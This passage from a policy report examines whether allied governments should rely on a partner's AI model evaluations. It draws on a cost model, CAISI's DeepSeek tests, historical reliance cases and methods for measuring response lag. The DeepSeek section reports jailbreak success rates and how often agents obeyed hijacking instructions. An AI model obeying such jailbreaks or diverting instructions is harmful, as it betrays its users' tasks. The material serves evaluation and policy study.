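where D is the chance that the AI model has the dangerous capability, L is the loss that the country could avoid by knowing in time, C is the cost of the test and T is the cost of any delay. L is smaller than the total damage an attack could do. If operators have already taken every useful precaution, or have none available, L is zero.

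Suppose an institute spends $60 million a year to test six models, or $10 million per model. Suppose also that one model in ten has the capability and that testing causes no delay. The table shows how large the avoidable loss must be for the second test to be worth its cost.

| Chance that each evaluator misses the danger | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.1 billion | $4.2 billion | $21.1 billion | never |
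| 20% | $0.6 billion | $1.3 billion | $6.3 billion | never |
| 50% | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion | $4.0 billion | never |

A national evaluation costs a small country nearly as much as a large one, but the small country has less to lose, so its case for testing alone is weaker. Sharing the cost with other countries would make testing easier to justify. Zelikow and colleagues note that partners can pool expertise and capital, and Just Security proposes standing joint assessments among close allies.

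False alarms add a cost. Let q be the probability that an evaluator reports a danger in a harmless model, and s the correlation between the two evaluators' false alarms. If the government acts whenever either evaluator gives a warning, the second test adds (1 − s)·q(1 − q) to the false alarm rate on harmless models. With F as the cost of needless precautions, the full rule becomes

D × (1 − r)·p(1 − p) × L > C + T + (1 − D) × (1 − s)·q(1 − q) × F

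If p = 0.2, q = 0.05 and both correlations are 0.5, the second test causes about 2.7 extra false alarms for every danger it catches that the partner missed, because nine in ten models in this example are harmless. At $100 million per false alarm, the break-even loss rises from $1.25 billion to about $1.5 billion. The extra false alarms are tolerable if they trigger a measure such as early patching, which costs little and does some good anyway, but they may not be if they lead to disconnecting hospitals from the internet.

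A government could instead act only when both evaluators report a danger. In this example, that would cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 2.6% but raise the miss rate from 20% to 28%, because either evaluator could now block a correct warning. The country would be paying for a second test and missing more dangers than if it relied on its partner's test alone.

All these numbers are invented. Nobody can estimate p or r from published reports, because a missed capability is discovered only when another tester or an attacker finds it. The break-even losses in the table differ by a factor of about fifty, so the model can't determine whether a particular country should pay for a second evaluation. Several conclusions hold whatever the values. A second test is worthless as a check if it repeats all of the partner's errors or if the government can't act on the result, however large the possible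 loss. If the two evaluators are equally good and the correlation between their errors is fixed, the second test prevents the most misses when each has a 50% chance of missing the danger. Allies should therefore assign their own testers to new and poorly understood risks before those that partners already measure reliably.

### The partner's interests: CAISI and DeepSeek

A partner's interests can bias its assessments. A government may exaggerate the faults of a rival country's products, which causes false alarms, or play down the dangers of its own, which causes missed threats. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek is a useful test of how far this happens, because an American agency was comparing Chinese products with American ones.

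NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes CAISI's tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, performed similarly for 35% less money on average. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives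 as the American models.

The political interest in the report was plain. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan, which had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, also encourages allies to adopt American AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, hoped the findings would win support for a ban on DeepSeek on government devices, Axios reported. CAISI was more cautious, and the news site MeriTalk quotes its disclaimers that the measurements have "methodological limitations" and that the report doesn't assert any model's superiority.

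In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, a developer of uncensored open models, attacks the report as protectionism. He objects that outsiders can't check the private benchmarks and that CAISI looked for Chinese bias but not American bias. He also argues that CAISI blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's own service, which sends data to China, and running the model on one's own computer, which doesn't. He adds that the report contains no evidence of hidden malicious code.

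Hartford's objection about bias is strong. An ally choosing between Chinese and American models would want to know the political leanings of both, and CAISI's mandate was to look for foreign influence. His distinction between local and hosted use is also correct, and it matters to anyone deciding whether to ban the app or the model itself. His complaint that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models is less convincing, since one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open-weight. The absence of hidden code also doesn't refute the findings on jailbreaks and hijacking. Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak and attributes this to lower spending on safety training, but users face the same weakness whatever its cause.

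Outsiders could check much of this by downloading the DeepSeek models and running the public benchmarks. They could also run similar hijacking tests, because NIST describes earlier CAISI experiments with AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich. They couldn't repeat the private tests, which can decide the outcome. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, the model scored level with American models about two months old on the benchmarks its developer chose, but about eight months behind the frontier on CAISI's own suite, which included non-public tasks. Evaluators have good reason to keep tasks private, since developers can train models on published ones. But an ally without access to the tasks can't tell whether the developer chose flattering tests or CAISI chose harsh ones. CAISI made the second less likely by committing to its overall suite in advance, and it reproduced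 one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out errors in its own set-up.

CAISI's later reports are the best evidence against a simple charge of bias, because they include findings that an agency trying to make American models look good would have had little reason to publish. It found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed the general picture on cost from the year before. In July 2026 it judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, ahead of any American one, and reported that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks had worked on it. The four cases it disclosed in which models found answers online all involved OpenAI models.

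Political interests seem to have affected the choice of questions, the presentation and the timing more than the measurements. The Just Security article, whose author supports restrictions on Chinese AI and saw the testing, reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leadership couldn't decide what to do. During those months, an ally that relied only on published results would have gained nothing from the test.

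## What does the record of reliance in other fields show?

AI has few cases so far in which an ally acted on a partner's assessment and later learned whether it was right. Intelligence, aviation, telecoms and medicine have many, and official inquiries examined the files of the worst ones.

### Iraq's weapons, 2002–03

In March 2003 Australia joined the American-led invasion of Iraq, whose government it believed was hiding chemical and biological weapons. Parliament of Australia's *The Independence of the Assessments*, a chapter of a committee's report on the affair, estimates that foreign partner agencies supplied about 97% of the intelligence behind that belief. The flow of reports grew tenfold in the last months before the war, but only 22% of the reports from those months came from sources with a proven record.

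Two Australian agencies turned this material into advice. The Office of National Assessments (ONA) reported to the prime minister, and the Defence Intelligence Organisation (DIO) served the armed forces. Both received raw reports as well as finished assessments from Washington and London, which is more than most allies get on AI. But they generally accepted their partners' ratings of each source's reliability. The *Report of the Inquiry into Australian Intelligence Agencies* (Flood, 2004) found that the descriptions of sources were mostly stock phrases and not much help. It also noted that analysts find foreign material harder to challenge when they have little else to compare it with.

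Britain had its own spies, but it too depended on a partner for an important part of the case. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces the British government's agreed assessments, judged that Iraq had recently made biological agents. According to the later British Iraq Inquiry, all the committee's assessments of their production rested on intelligence about mobile facilities. The reports came through another government's intelligence agency, and Britain's Secret Intelligence Service had no direct access to the informant. He is widely identified as the Iraqi engineer whom American files called Curveball, and German intelligence controlled access to him.

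Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, led the official review. Its report, *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (Butler, 2004), called the liaison service's reports on biological agents seriously flawed. If they had conveyed the informant's words correctly, they would have supported at most a claim that Iraq could start production, not that it held recently made stocks. The British therefore made a serious error even though they read the reports correctly, because the mistake had occurred before the reports reached them. Some CIA officers had strong doubts about Curveball in late 2002 and raised them with senior colleagues, who did not act on them.

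An error of this kind spreads easily among allies. Suppose an analyst in Canberra reads American and British assessments that both mention mobile laboratories. Unless both documents identify the informant, the analyst can't tell that they rely on the same person, and the second document looks like confirmation of the first. Each additional partner that repeats the claim makes it appear better supported. In the formula for shared errors, the correlation between the British and American mistakes on this point was close to 1.

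Allies sometimes screened out partners' reports. Part of the American case came from a defector linked to an Iraqi exile group, whose reporting had been retracted before the main American estimate of October 2002. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, still relied on it in his address to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The same report had reached SIS, but SIS never issued it, so it did not affect British assessments, as the JIC's chairman recorded in a minute that the Iraq Inquiry quotes.

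Australia also provides something close to a natural experiment. ONA and DIO had access to the same information, and until January 2003 they reached much the same conclusions. Then ONA decided that Iraq must have weapons of mass destruction, largely because of growing evidence that Iraq was deceiving the UN inspectors. DIO still considered the intelligence inconclusive, and Flood judged that events had justified its caution. DIO had six to ten weapons analysts on Iraq, all with relevant technical training or experience, and several had worked with the UN inspectors. ONA had one or two, none with a specific technical background in these weapons. One disagreement can't prove that expertise made the difference, since the agencies also differed in style and audience. But it suggests that two teams can make partly independent errors even when they work from the same foreign material, so an ally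 may gain something from skilled analysts before it has any access of its own.

The parliamentary committee said it couldn't tell how independent the Australian agencies had been overall, and thought that an agency so reliant on foreign material would find independence hard to maintain. Flood was more positive. He listed claims on which Australian agencies had kept to a different or more cautious line than their allies, including Iraq's supposed attempts to buy uranium in Niger, its mobile biological laboratories and its links to al-Qaeda. His view should be treated with some care because he had once run ONA, but he had examined the agencies' records and his examples are specific. On the central question of whether Iraq had the weapons, however, Australia was wrong along with its allies. Flood doubted that better procedures would have changed that judgement, though he thought they might have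 led to more qualifications and some alternative scenarios.

The Australians could also have looked to France and Germany, which opposed the war. ONA had received no material on Iraq from either country, because both were outside the usual sharing arrangements. The agencies also knew too little about the politics behind the intelligence they were reading. A small group in the Pentagon, the Office of Special Plans, was feeding defectors' stories into the American debate. According to the Parliament of Australia inquiry, DIO appeared unaware of it, despite having four liaison officers in Washington.

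Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion of Iraq. The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) sets out what Britain changed. Most of the money and effort behind these changes went into checking and questioning information rather than collecting more. The Secret Intelligence Service appointed a full-time senior officer to oversee the quality of its reporting and the evaluation of its sources, and the agencies agreed on standard terms for describing sources. A new team would routinely challenge the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments, and the staff who drafted them would grow by about a third.

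The analogy with AI is weakest for capability evaluations. Iraq was hiding what it had, and nobody could check an informant's claims by repeating a test. Anyone with access to a model can repeat an evaluation, so a partner's mistake is much easier to find. The analogy is stronger for threat assessments, where governments again depend on secret reports about what hostile groups intend, and for Chinese models that neither the British nor the US government can test.

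One British failure applies directly to AI assessments. The Butler review found that the government's public dossier of September 2002, which drew on JIC assessments, omitted the committee's warnings about how little intelligence supported some of the judgements. A foreign minister could just as easily receive UK AISI's April finding on Mythos without its qualifiers, which are that the networks were undefended and that there were ten attempts.

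### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2017–21

Airlines fly the same aircraft everywhere, so aviation regulators rely heavily on each other. The regulator in the manufacturer's country does the main examination, and the others validate its certificate with a much smaller review. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated that certificate the same month. The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees, so EASA was relying partly on the manufacturer's own assessment.

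The weak point in the Boeing 737 MAX was MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down on a signal from a single sensor. A faulty signal set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. A panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators later found that Boeing's certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently, and so did foreign regulators who worked from the American file.

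The regulators stopped relying on the FAA within three days of the second crash.

| Date in March 2019 | Foreign regulators | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | China and Indonesia ground the aircraft | Tells other regulators that the aircraft is airworthy |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, Britain and EASA suspend flights | Says it has no basis for a grounding |
| 13 | Canada suspends flights, citing satellite tracking data | Grounds the aircraft, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site |

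China, Singapore and the Europeans had no better data than the FAA, but they took a different view of how to act under uncertainty. Britain's regulator said it was acting because it did not yet have enough information from the flight recorder. For these regulators, two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months were enough to stop flights until somebody could explain the crashes, whereas the FAA wanted evidence of a common cause first. A government can therefore reach its own decision without its own test, provided it has a precaution available and is willing to accept the drawbacks.

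The FAA did have one relevant document that was not public. After the Lion Air crash, its staff had estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix. A committee of the US House of Representatives released the analysis in December 2019.

Before the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service, EASA took back work it had previously left to the FAA. In April 2019 it told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's design changes itself and carry out a broader review of the design. Its pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The FAA lifted its grounding on 18 November 2020, and EASA followed ten weeks later, on 27 January 2021. EASA's conditions differed slightly from the FAA's. EASA explicitly allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning that could distract them, and it temporarily barred using the autopilot on certain high-precision landings.

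Ten weeks was a short delay after a grounding of 20 months. It led to two changes to operating rules and, probably more important, gave European passengers a reason to board the aircraft that did not depend on the FAA's damaged reputation. EASA could make its own assessment because it employs engineers who certify Airbus aircraft. Europe's connection to Airbus also gives it a commercial interest in being strict with Boeing, although the small differences in the final conditions hardly suggest that EASA abused its position.

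EASA could remove the danger at home by closing European airspace, but no ally can do the same by banning an AI model. An AI incident also may not be as visible as a crash, so it may be far less obvious when to stop trusting a partner's assessment. Most allies lack anything like EASA's staff because they have no AI developer comparable to Airbus.

### Huawei and Britain's own test centre, 2010–20

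Britain made its own assessment of Huawei instead of relying on anyone else's. From 2010, a dedicated centre in Banbury examined the Chinese company's telecoms equipment before and during its use in British networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances, while the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ guided the technical work. Members of Parliament criticised this arrangement in 2013 because it looked like self-policing. From 2014, an oversight board, later chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published annual reports on the centre's work.

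The board was frank in those reports. In 2018 it said it could give only limited assurance that it could manage the risks from Huawei's equipment, and in March 2019 it reported serious defects in how the company wrote and maintained software. One product contained dozens of copies of the same security library in several versions, some of them with known flaws. The NCSC did not attribute the defects to Chinese state interference.

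The testers also had trouble proving that the source code they had inspected was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's process for building software did not reliably produce the same result twice. WHO would call this a failure to establish sameness of product. The centre could not prove the match even with access to the source code, its own staff and years of experience.

American officials wanted Britain to exclude Huawei altogether, and warned that intelligence sharing could suffer if it didn't. In January 2020 the British government decided against a ban, but kept Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the 5G network and capped its share of the rest at 35%. This independent policy, based in good part on British technical advice, lasted less than six months.

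In May 2020 Washington restricted Huawei's use of American technology to design and make chips. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and was no longer confident that the risk could be managed. On 14 July ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. They estimated that the year's decisions on Huawei would delay 5G by two to three years in total and cost up to £2 billion.

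People still dispute whether Britain gave in to pressure or responded to new technical facts. Ministers gave the technical reason, which is plausible because years of test results were of little use in judging products that Huawei had yet to design. But the government also faced a revolt by its own members of Parliament and open displeasure from the White House. Either way, Britain reversed its policy because of an American decision on export rules, over which the British centre that tested Huawei's equipment had no influence.

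Testing could not have answered the main question, which was whether a supplier might have to obey directions from a foreign government. Australia banned Huawei from its 5G networks on that ground in August 2018, without a testing centre like Britain's in Banbury. The decision was a judgement about Chinese law and intentions, and a supplier with flawless software would not have escaped the ban. The Banbury centre was useful for finding flaws that no 5G policy would have made harmless, such as those it found in broadband equipment in 2019, which were so serious that British operators had to take exceptional measures.

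The comparison with AI breaks down because Washington's relationship to the developers is different. In the Banbury case, Washington wanted allies to reject a rival's product, and the rival welcomed inspection because it wanted to sell. Most developers of frontier models are based in the United States. American leverage over an allied AI institute could well be greater than over Banbury, because the United States influences access to both the models and the chips.

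### Medicines

Medicines regulators have the longest record of formal reliance, and the time saved is the easiest benefit to measure. Singapore, Australia and Britain all offer shorter routes for a medicine that a trusted foreign regulator has already approved. The official time limits and targets below are as they stood in January 2024, when Britain introduced its current route.

| Regulator | Full assessment | Using a foreign assessment |
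|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 270 working days | 180 or 60 working days |
| Australia | 255 working days | 175 or 120 working days |
| United Kingdom | 150 days | 110 or 60 days |

Time limits and targets for reviews don't guarantee quick approvals, and they apply only after a company submits its application, which in small markets often happens late. Project Orbis, a joint programme for cancer medicines, dealt with both problems. Companies apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and to partner regulators at about the same time, and the regulators share their reviews. In its first year, according to FDA staff, partner countries received applications a median of 0.6 months after the FDA did. The median time to approval was 4.4 months in the partner countries and 4.2 in the United States. The programme selects promising medicines, so these figures can't be compared directly with those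 for ordinary approvals, but they do show that smaller countries need not wait long after a large one.

The safeguards are quite strict. Singapore's 60-day route is open only to medicines that at least two of its chosen reference regulators have approved. Britain calls its scheme an "international recognition procedure", but its regulator still makes a targeted assessment and can refuse approval, so in WHO's terms it is reliance rather than recognition. Where regulators do accept each other's work outright, they have usually spent years checking each other first. In 1998 the European Union and the United States signed an agreement on recognising factory inspections, but it never fully came into operation. They tried again in 2017, and the FDA then assessed each EU member state's inspectorate separately, finishing for human medicines in July 2019.

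Under the rule requiring two approvals, both regulators normally see the same company's trials, so a flaw in the trials can mislead both. The rule still helps when regulators weigh the same evidence differently. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in June 2021 against the advice of its own outside experts. Six months later, the European Medicines Agency's committee recommended refusing it. Relying on the FDA alone would have given a country a fast route to a drug whose benefit was in serious doubt, which requiring both approvals would have prevented.

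The best-known argument for a separate reviewer is the case of thalidomide, which went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and in Britain in 1958. When an American company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, did not accept the foreign experience as sufficient and kept asking for more data. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, but very few of them were in the United States, where it never reached the market. Kelsey relied on a careful reading of the company's file and her authority to find it inadequate, without running a trial of her own.

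Much of this could transfer to AI, particularly the practice of auditing a partner before trusting it, but the timetable would be too slow. Singapore's fastest route takes about twelve weeks, and a newer version of Mythos Preview appeared in far less time. Regulators in every country can also request a standard file on a medicine, but there is no such file for a frontier model, and the partner may not be obliged to share what it has.

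### The CVE catalogue in April 2025

Allies can also lose a service whose quality they have never doubted. Since 1999 the CVE programme has assigned identifying numbers to publicly known software flaws, so that a supplier in Texas and a hospital in Lisbon can be sure they mean the same flaw. Security tools and government warnings worldwide use these numbers. The American non-profit MITRE runs the catalogue, and the US government pays for it.

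On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the board of the CVE programme, which catalogues software vulnerabilities, that its contract to run the programme would expire the next day. CISA, the American cyber security agency that funds the work, extended the contract for eleven months at the last moment, and the catalogue kept running. But foreign governments had learned that a tool they used every day depended on a single contract with an American agency, over which they had no say.

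Several alternatives appeared within weeks. Members of the CVE board announced a foundation to make the programme independent. Luxembourg's computer emergency response centre, CIRCL, launched GCVE, which lets organisations assign numbers without going through a central authority. In May the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, opened the European Vulnerability Database. A 2022 EU law had already required the database, but the funding scare made its purpose much easier to explain.

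The two European systems are only partly independent of the American one. Both were built to work with CVE numbers, which is sensible because competing names for the same flaw would slow repairs. They give Europe somewhere to publish and look up flaws if the American service fails, but they don't replace the people who supply most of the entries. The need for their work will grow if models such as Mythos find flaws as quickly as their developers claim, because each flaw needs a number and a description before a foreign operator can search for it.

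## How can the lag between states' responses be measured?

*Response lag* is the time between a defined starting event and a defined government action, or between two states' equivalent actions. Aviation and medicines regulators date most of their official steps, so anyone can calculate the lag between them. Governments keep less complete records of their responses to new AI models, and researchers have to choose which events to compare.

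### Five dates for each state

Five dates are enough to calculate the lag and see where it arose.

1. The starting event is the same for every state, for example a developer's announcement of a model.
2. Access is the day a state's own testers can first use the model or, if the state relies on a partner, the day it receives the partner's findings.
3. The first assessment is the day officials finish their first judgement of the danger, from their own tests or a partner's.
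4. The decision is the day a minister or agency with the power to act chooses a measure.
5. The measure is in force on the day it takes effect.

The *lag since the starting event* runs from the first date to the fifth. The intervals between the five dates divide it into waits for access, assessment, decision and implementation. The *lag behind the first mover* is the time from the day the quickest state's measure took effect to the day another state's did. Here is an invented example with two states.

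| Part of the lag | State that tests | State that relies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for access | −20 days | 30 days | +50 days |
| Assessment | 25 days | 5 days | −20 days |
| Decision | 10 days | 5 days | −5 days |
| Implementation | 5 days | 10 days | +5 days |
| Lag since the announcement | 20 days | 50 days | +30 days |

The testing state had the model 20 days before the announcement, so its wait for access is negative. The relying state finished 30 days after the testing state. Late access put it 50 days behind, but it made up some of that time because it had no tests to run. To catch up, it should try to get its partner's report earlier, since speeding up its own officials could save only a few days.

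Some governments decide first and assess later, as some regulators did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before anyone had explained the crashes. A researcher should record such a case as a decision without a prior assessment.

Researchers also have to choose the starting event carefully, because a developer may announce a model, give it to selected customers, replace it with a stronger version and open it to the public on four different days. A state's lag since the starting event depends on which day they choose. Its lag behind the first state to respond doesn't, because the starting date cancels out, but researchers can't use that measure to tell whether every state was slow.

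### What fixes each date

| Date | Best evidence | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Starting event | The developer's dated announcement | Missing a later, stronger version of the model |
| Access | A test report that names the version and the day testing began | Using the day the parties announced an agreement |
| First assessment | The date on the finished report | Using the day of publication |
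| Decision | Minutes, a signed order or an official statement | Treating a plan reported in the press as a decision |
| Measure in force | The official gazette, or the published advice | Assuming that operators have complied |

Measuring the lag from publication dates can produce an error of months, as the delay to CAISI's DeepSeek-R1 results shows. It can also hide a lag entirely. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) accompanied UK AISI's results on the Zero Energy network, so the publication dates show no gap between Britain's assessment and its public warning. But AISI had built its harder test networks in consultation with the NCSC, which probably knew the results well before the public did.

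Government actions also differ in strength, so a researcher should code them separately. A closed briefing, like the one Plattner gave German legislators in May, shows that officials knew something by that day, but it protects nobody. A public warning is a weak measure that takes effect on publication. A binding order takes effect when operators must obey it, which may be months after a minister signs it. One state could issue a warning after five days but have no order in effect until day 90, and comparing its warning with another state's order would be meaningless.

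Secret measures can rarely be dated exactly. If a minister reveals in September that network operators received confidential instructions "in the spring", the researcher knows only that this happened between March and May. The researcher should calculate the lag from both the earliest and the latest possible date and report both results. Otherwise, states that do much of their security work in secret will look slower than they are.

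### States that have not acted yet

Some states may not have acted by the time a study ends. Statisticians call such cases *censored*. The researcher knows that the lag is longer than the period of observation, but not how much longer.

Suppose four states act 10, 20, 40 and 60 days after an announcement, and a fifth has not acted when observation ends on day 90. The mean of the four is 32.5 days, which understates the lag because it leaves out the slowest state. The mean of all five cannot be calculated from these data. It would be about 44 days if the fifth state acted on day 91, and higher if it acted later. The median of all five is 40 days even if the fifth state never acts, because the third state to act is the middle one. A researcher can calculate the median once more than half of the states have acted.

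*Survival analysis* is the branch of statistics that deals with censored waiting times. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a trial. Its standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, gives the share of states that have not yet acted by day t:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all action dates up to t

For each date when a state acts, d is the number of states that act and n is the number still under observation that had not acted before that date. In the example, S falls from 100% to 80% on day 10, then to 60%, 40% and 20%, and stays at 20% until day 90.

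The method becomes more useful than simple counting when observation ends on different days for different states. Suppose the third state stops publishing on day 30, so nobody sees it act on day 40. S stays at 60% from day 20 until day 60, when one of the two states still under observation acts and S halves to 30%. One state's missing records therefore raise the estimated median from 40 days to 60.

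The calculation also assumes that states we can no longer observe are about as likely to act as those we can. A government that goes silent because it is preparing a secret order would violate that assumption. A state that has examined the danger and decided to do nothing isn't late, so it needs a separate code.

With so few states, the results are very uncertain. If the five lags were a random sample of how such governments behave, the range from the shortest to the longest would contain the true median 93.75% of the time (1 − 2 × 0.5⁵), just short of the usual 95%. In the example, that range runs from 10 days to an unknown number above 90. Differences between groups could also be due to chance. If two of the five states test models themselves, both would act before the other three one time in ten by chance alone.

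### Fifty years of drug-lag studies

Since the 1970s, researchers have compared how quickly countries get new medicines. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) covered 1962 to 1971. Of the drugs that both countries introduced at different times, about twice as many appeared first in Britain as in the United States. Nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. An average delay for the shared drugs would have left out the drugs available in only one country.

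Little had changed by the 1980s. According to *The drug lag* (1989), between 1977 and 1987 Britain was first with 114 new drugs and the United States with 41, while 70 drugs were available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States. The American lag was 1.9 years in both 1978–82 and 1983–87, but it varied by type of drug, from 0.8 years for drugs against infections to 5.1 years for respiratory drugs. *The drug lag issue* (1992), a review of the whole literature, considers delay separately from the number of drugs introduced. Most studies put the United States, Norway and Sweden among the slowest countries, but only the United States and Norway had introduced far fewer drugs than the rest.

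A drug may be introduced late because the regulator was slow or because the company applied late, and the date of introduction alone can't distinguish the two. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* (Papanicolas, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) measures them separately. It follows the 241 drugs that American or European regulators approved between 2014 and 2018 through five regulators until the end of 2022.

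| Regulator | Share of the drugs it received | Median wait for the application, months | Median review, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 98% | 0.0 | 9.6 |
| European Union | 85% | 0.6 | 14.1 |
| Canada | 71% | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| Japan | 49% | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| Australia | 63% | 18.5 | 11.6 |

The wait for the application starts on the day a company first applied to any of the five regulators. Most of the difference between countries arose before the later regulators received an application. Companies applied sooner in larger markets, and about six months sooner for drugs with moderate or high medical value.

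Collaboration between regulators has mainly shortened the same wait. Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and Britain divide some reviews among themselves. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025) reports that Australia received applications for medicines reviewed this way a median of 374 days sooner than for others, but reviewed them only 27 days faster. Two of the three authors work for the drug company Eli Lilly, and companies choose which medicines to submit to the scheme, so it may not account for the whole difference. Even so, an AI institute that timed only its own testing could easily miss the longest part of its country's lag.

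The study by Papanicolas and colleagues also illustrates two problems with dividing a lag into parts. Australia's median wait and median review add up to about 30 months. Subtracting the American review of 9.6 months gives a gap of some 20 months between American and Australian approval, but the actual median was 11.9 months. Medians of the parts generally don't add up to the median of the whole. In addition, 47% of the Australian application dates were missing, so the figures describe different sets of drugs. A researcher should therefore divide each state's lag separately, as in the invented example, before taking any averages.

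Censoring can even reverse a conclusion. *Transition from drug lag to drug loss in pediatric oncology* (Yamada, Sato and Hirakawa, 2026) examined 77 uses of cancer drugs that the American regulator had approved for children. Among those that Japan also approved, the median delay fell from 48.9 months before 2017 to 21.1 months afterwards. But the share that Japan approved fell from 9 of 11 to 21 of 66. The main analysis of delays treated ten uses still under development in Japan as censored and left out the other 37 that Japan had not approved.

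The recency of the later approvals might explain some of the drop, but not much, since the share is still only 17 of 51 without the American approvals of 2024 and 2025. Japan had become faster with the drugs it approved but was approving far fewer of them. An allied government could likewise report shorter response times to AI threats while ignoring more of them.

Unusually long delays also distort the mean. *Approval Lag for Ablation Catheters*, on devices for treating irregular heartbeats, reports a mean delay of 46.2 months between European and Japanese approval, but a median of 23.5 months. It counted only the 26 devices that Europe, Japan and the United States had all approved.

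### The American and Chinese vulnerability databases

The United States and China each run a national database of software flaws. *The Dragon Is Winning* (2017), by the security company Recorded Future, compared how quickly the two databases listed 17,940 flaws that appeared in both over two years. It measured the time from each flaw's first mention anywhere on the web.

| Days from first mention to listing | American database | Chinese database |
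|---|---|---|
| Mean | 33 | 13 |
| 75% of flaws listed | 20 | 6 |
| 90% of flaws listed | 92 | 18 |

Both means are longer than the time it took to list three quarters of the flaws, because some entries came extremely late. As with medicines, much of the lag was time spent waiting for material. The American database listed a flaw only after its CVE entry appeared, and software companies often filed these entries late, whereas the Chinese database's staff searched the web themselves. When a company coordinated its announcement with the American database, the Chinese database listed the flaw a median of one day after the American one.

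The comparison left out 1,746 flaws that the Chinese database had listed and the American one had not, so the true American lag was longer. *Thoughts about CNNVD vs. US NVD* (jericho, 2017), a post first published by a rival company, goes further and argues that the difference between 13 and 33 days is irrelevant if an attacker uses a flaw that neither database lists. The rival was selling a database that listed more flaws, but the argument is right, and it applies to dangerous AI models that no government has tested.

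Recorded Future's *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* examined the exceptions. The Chinese database belongs to an office of that ministry, China's civilian intelligence service. The company identified 268 flaws that the Americans had listed within six days and the Chinese only after more than 28 days. One, in Microsoft Office, was listed in the Chinese database 57 days after its disclosure, while a suspected Chinese hacking group was using it. The company concluded that the ministry was probably holding back useful flaws for its own operations.

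Some of the statistics behind that conclusion are weak. About 43% of the 268 flaws were highly severe, compared with a third of all flaws. But the company had selected flaws that the Americans listed quickly, and the Americans list severe flaws faster, so one would expect a high share anyway. The company also found that the American database was the first to list 31 of 32 flaws exploited by malware linked to Chinese state hackers, compared with 11 of 13 for malware linked to the American NSA. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

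Moriuchi and Ladd (2018) reported much stronger evidence a few months later in *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence*. They rechecked the 268 entries and found that the Chinese database had backdated 267 of them, by 57 days on average. It had also backdated 72 of 75 newer late entries, but had made no changes to the ordinary entries they checked. The company could prove the changes to its two main examples with screenshots from October 2017. One of those examples had since been backdated by 236 days.

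The ministry's motive remains an inference, but routine corrections seem unlikely to affect almost every embarrassing date in the sample and none of the ordinary ones. Researchers who study how states respond to AI threats should save a dated copy of each warning or report the day it appears, because any government that wants to look quick, not just China's, has a reason to alter its records.

### What a delay means in capability growth

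A 60-day lag matters more when models are improving quickly. If capability doubles at a steady rate, it grows during the lag by a factor of

2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

with both times in the same unit. At a doubling time of four months, 60 days corresponds to a factor of about 1.4.

The doubling time refers to a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI uses 80% reliability for cyber tasks. Its estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and leaving out any single model keeps the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Using data from METR, an American non-profit that tests models on software tasks, AISI calculates 4.2 months, or 4 with Mythos Preview included. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety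 researchers find* reports estimates by Lyptus Research of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 since 2024.

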